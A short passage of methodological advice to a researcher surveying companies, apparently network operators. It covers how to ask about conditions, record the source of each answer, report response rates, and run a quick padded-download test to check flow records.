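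The researcher can reduce these problems by asking about the conditions one at a time, before she shows her results. For each answer, she should record whether it comes from a document, a measurement or an opinion. She should report how many companies she asked, how many answered, what jobs the respondents had and whether they already ran the kind of model in question. If an operator is willing to run a test, ten minutes with a test phone and a padded download would show whether the padding reaches the flow record.
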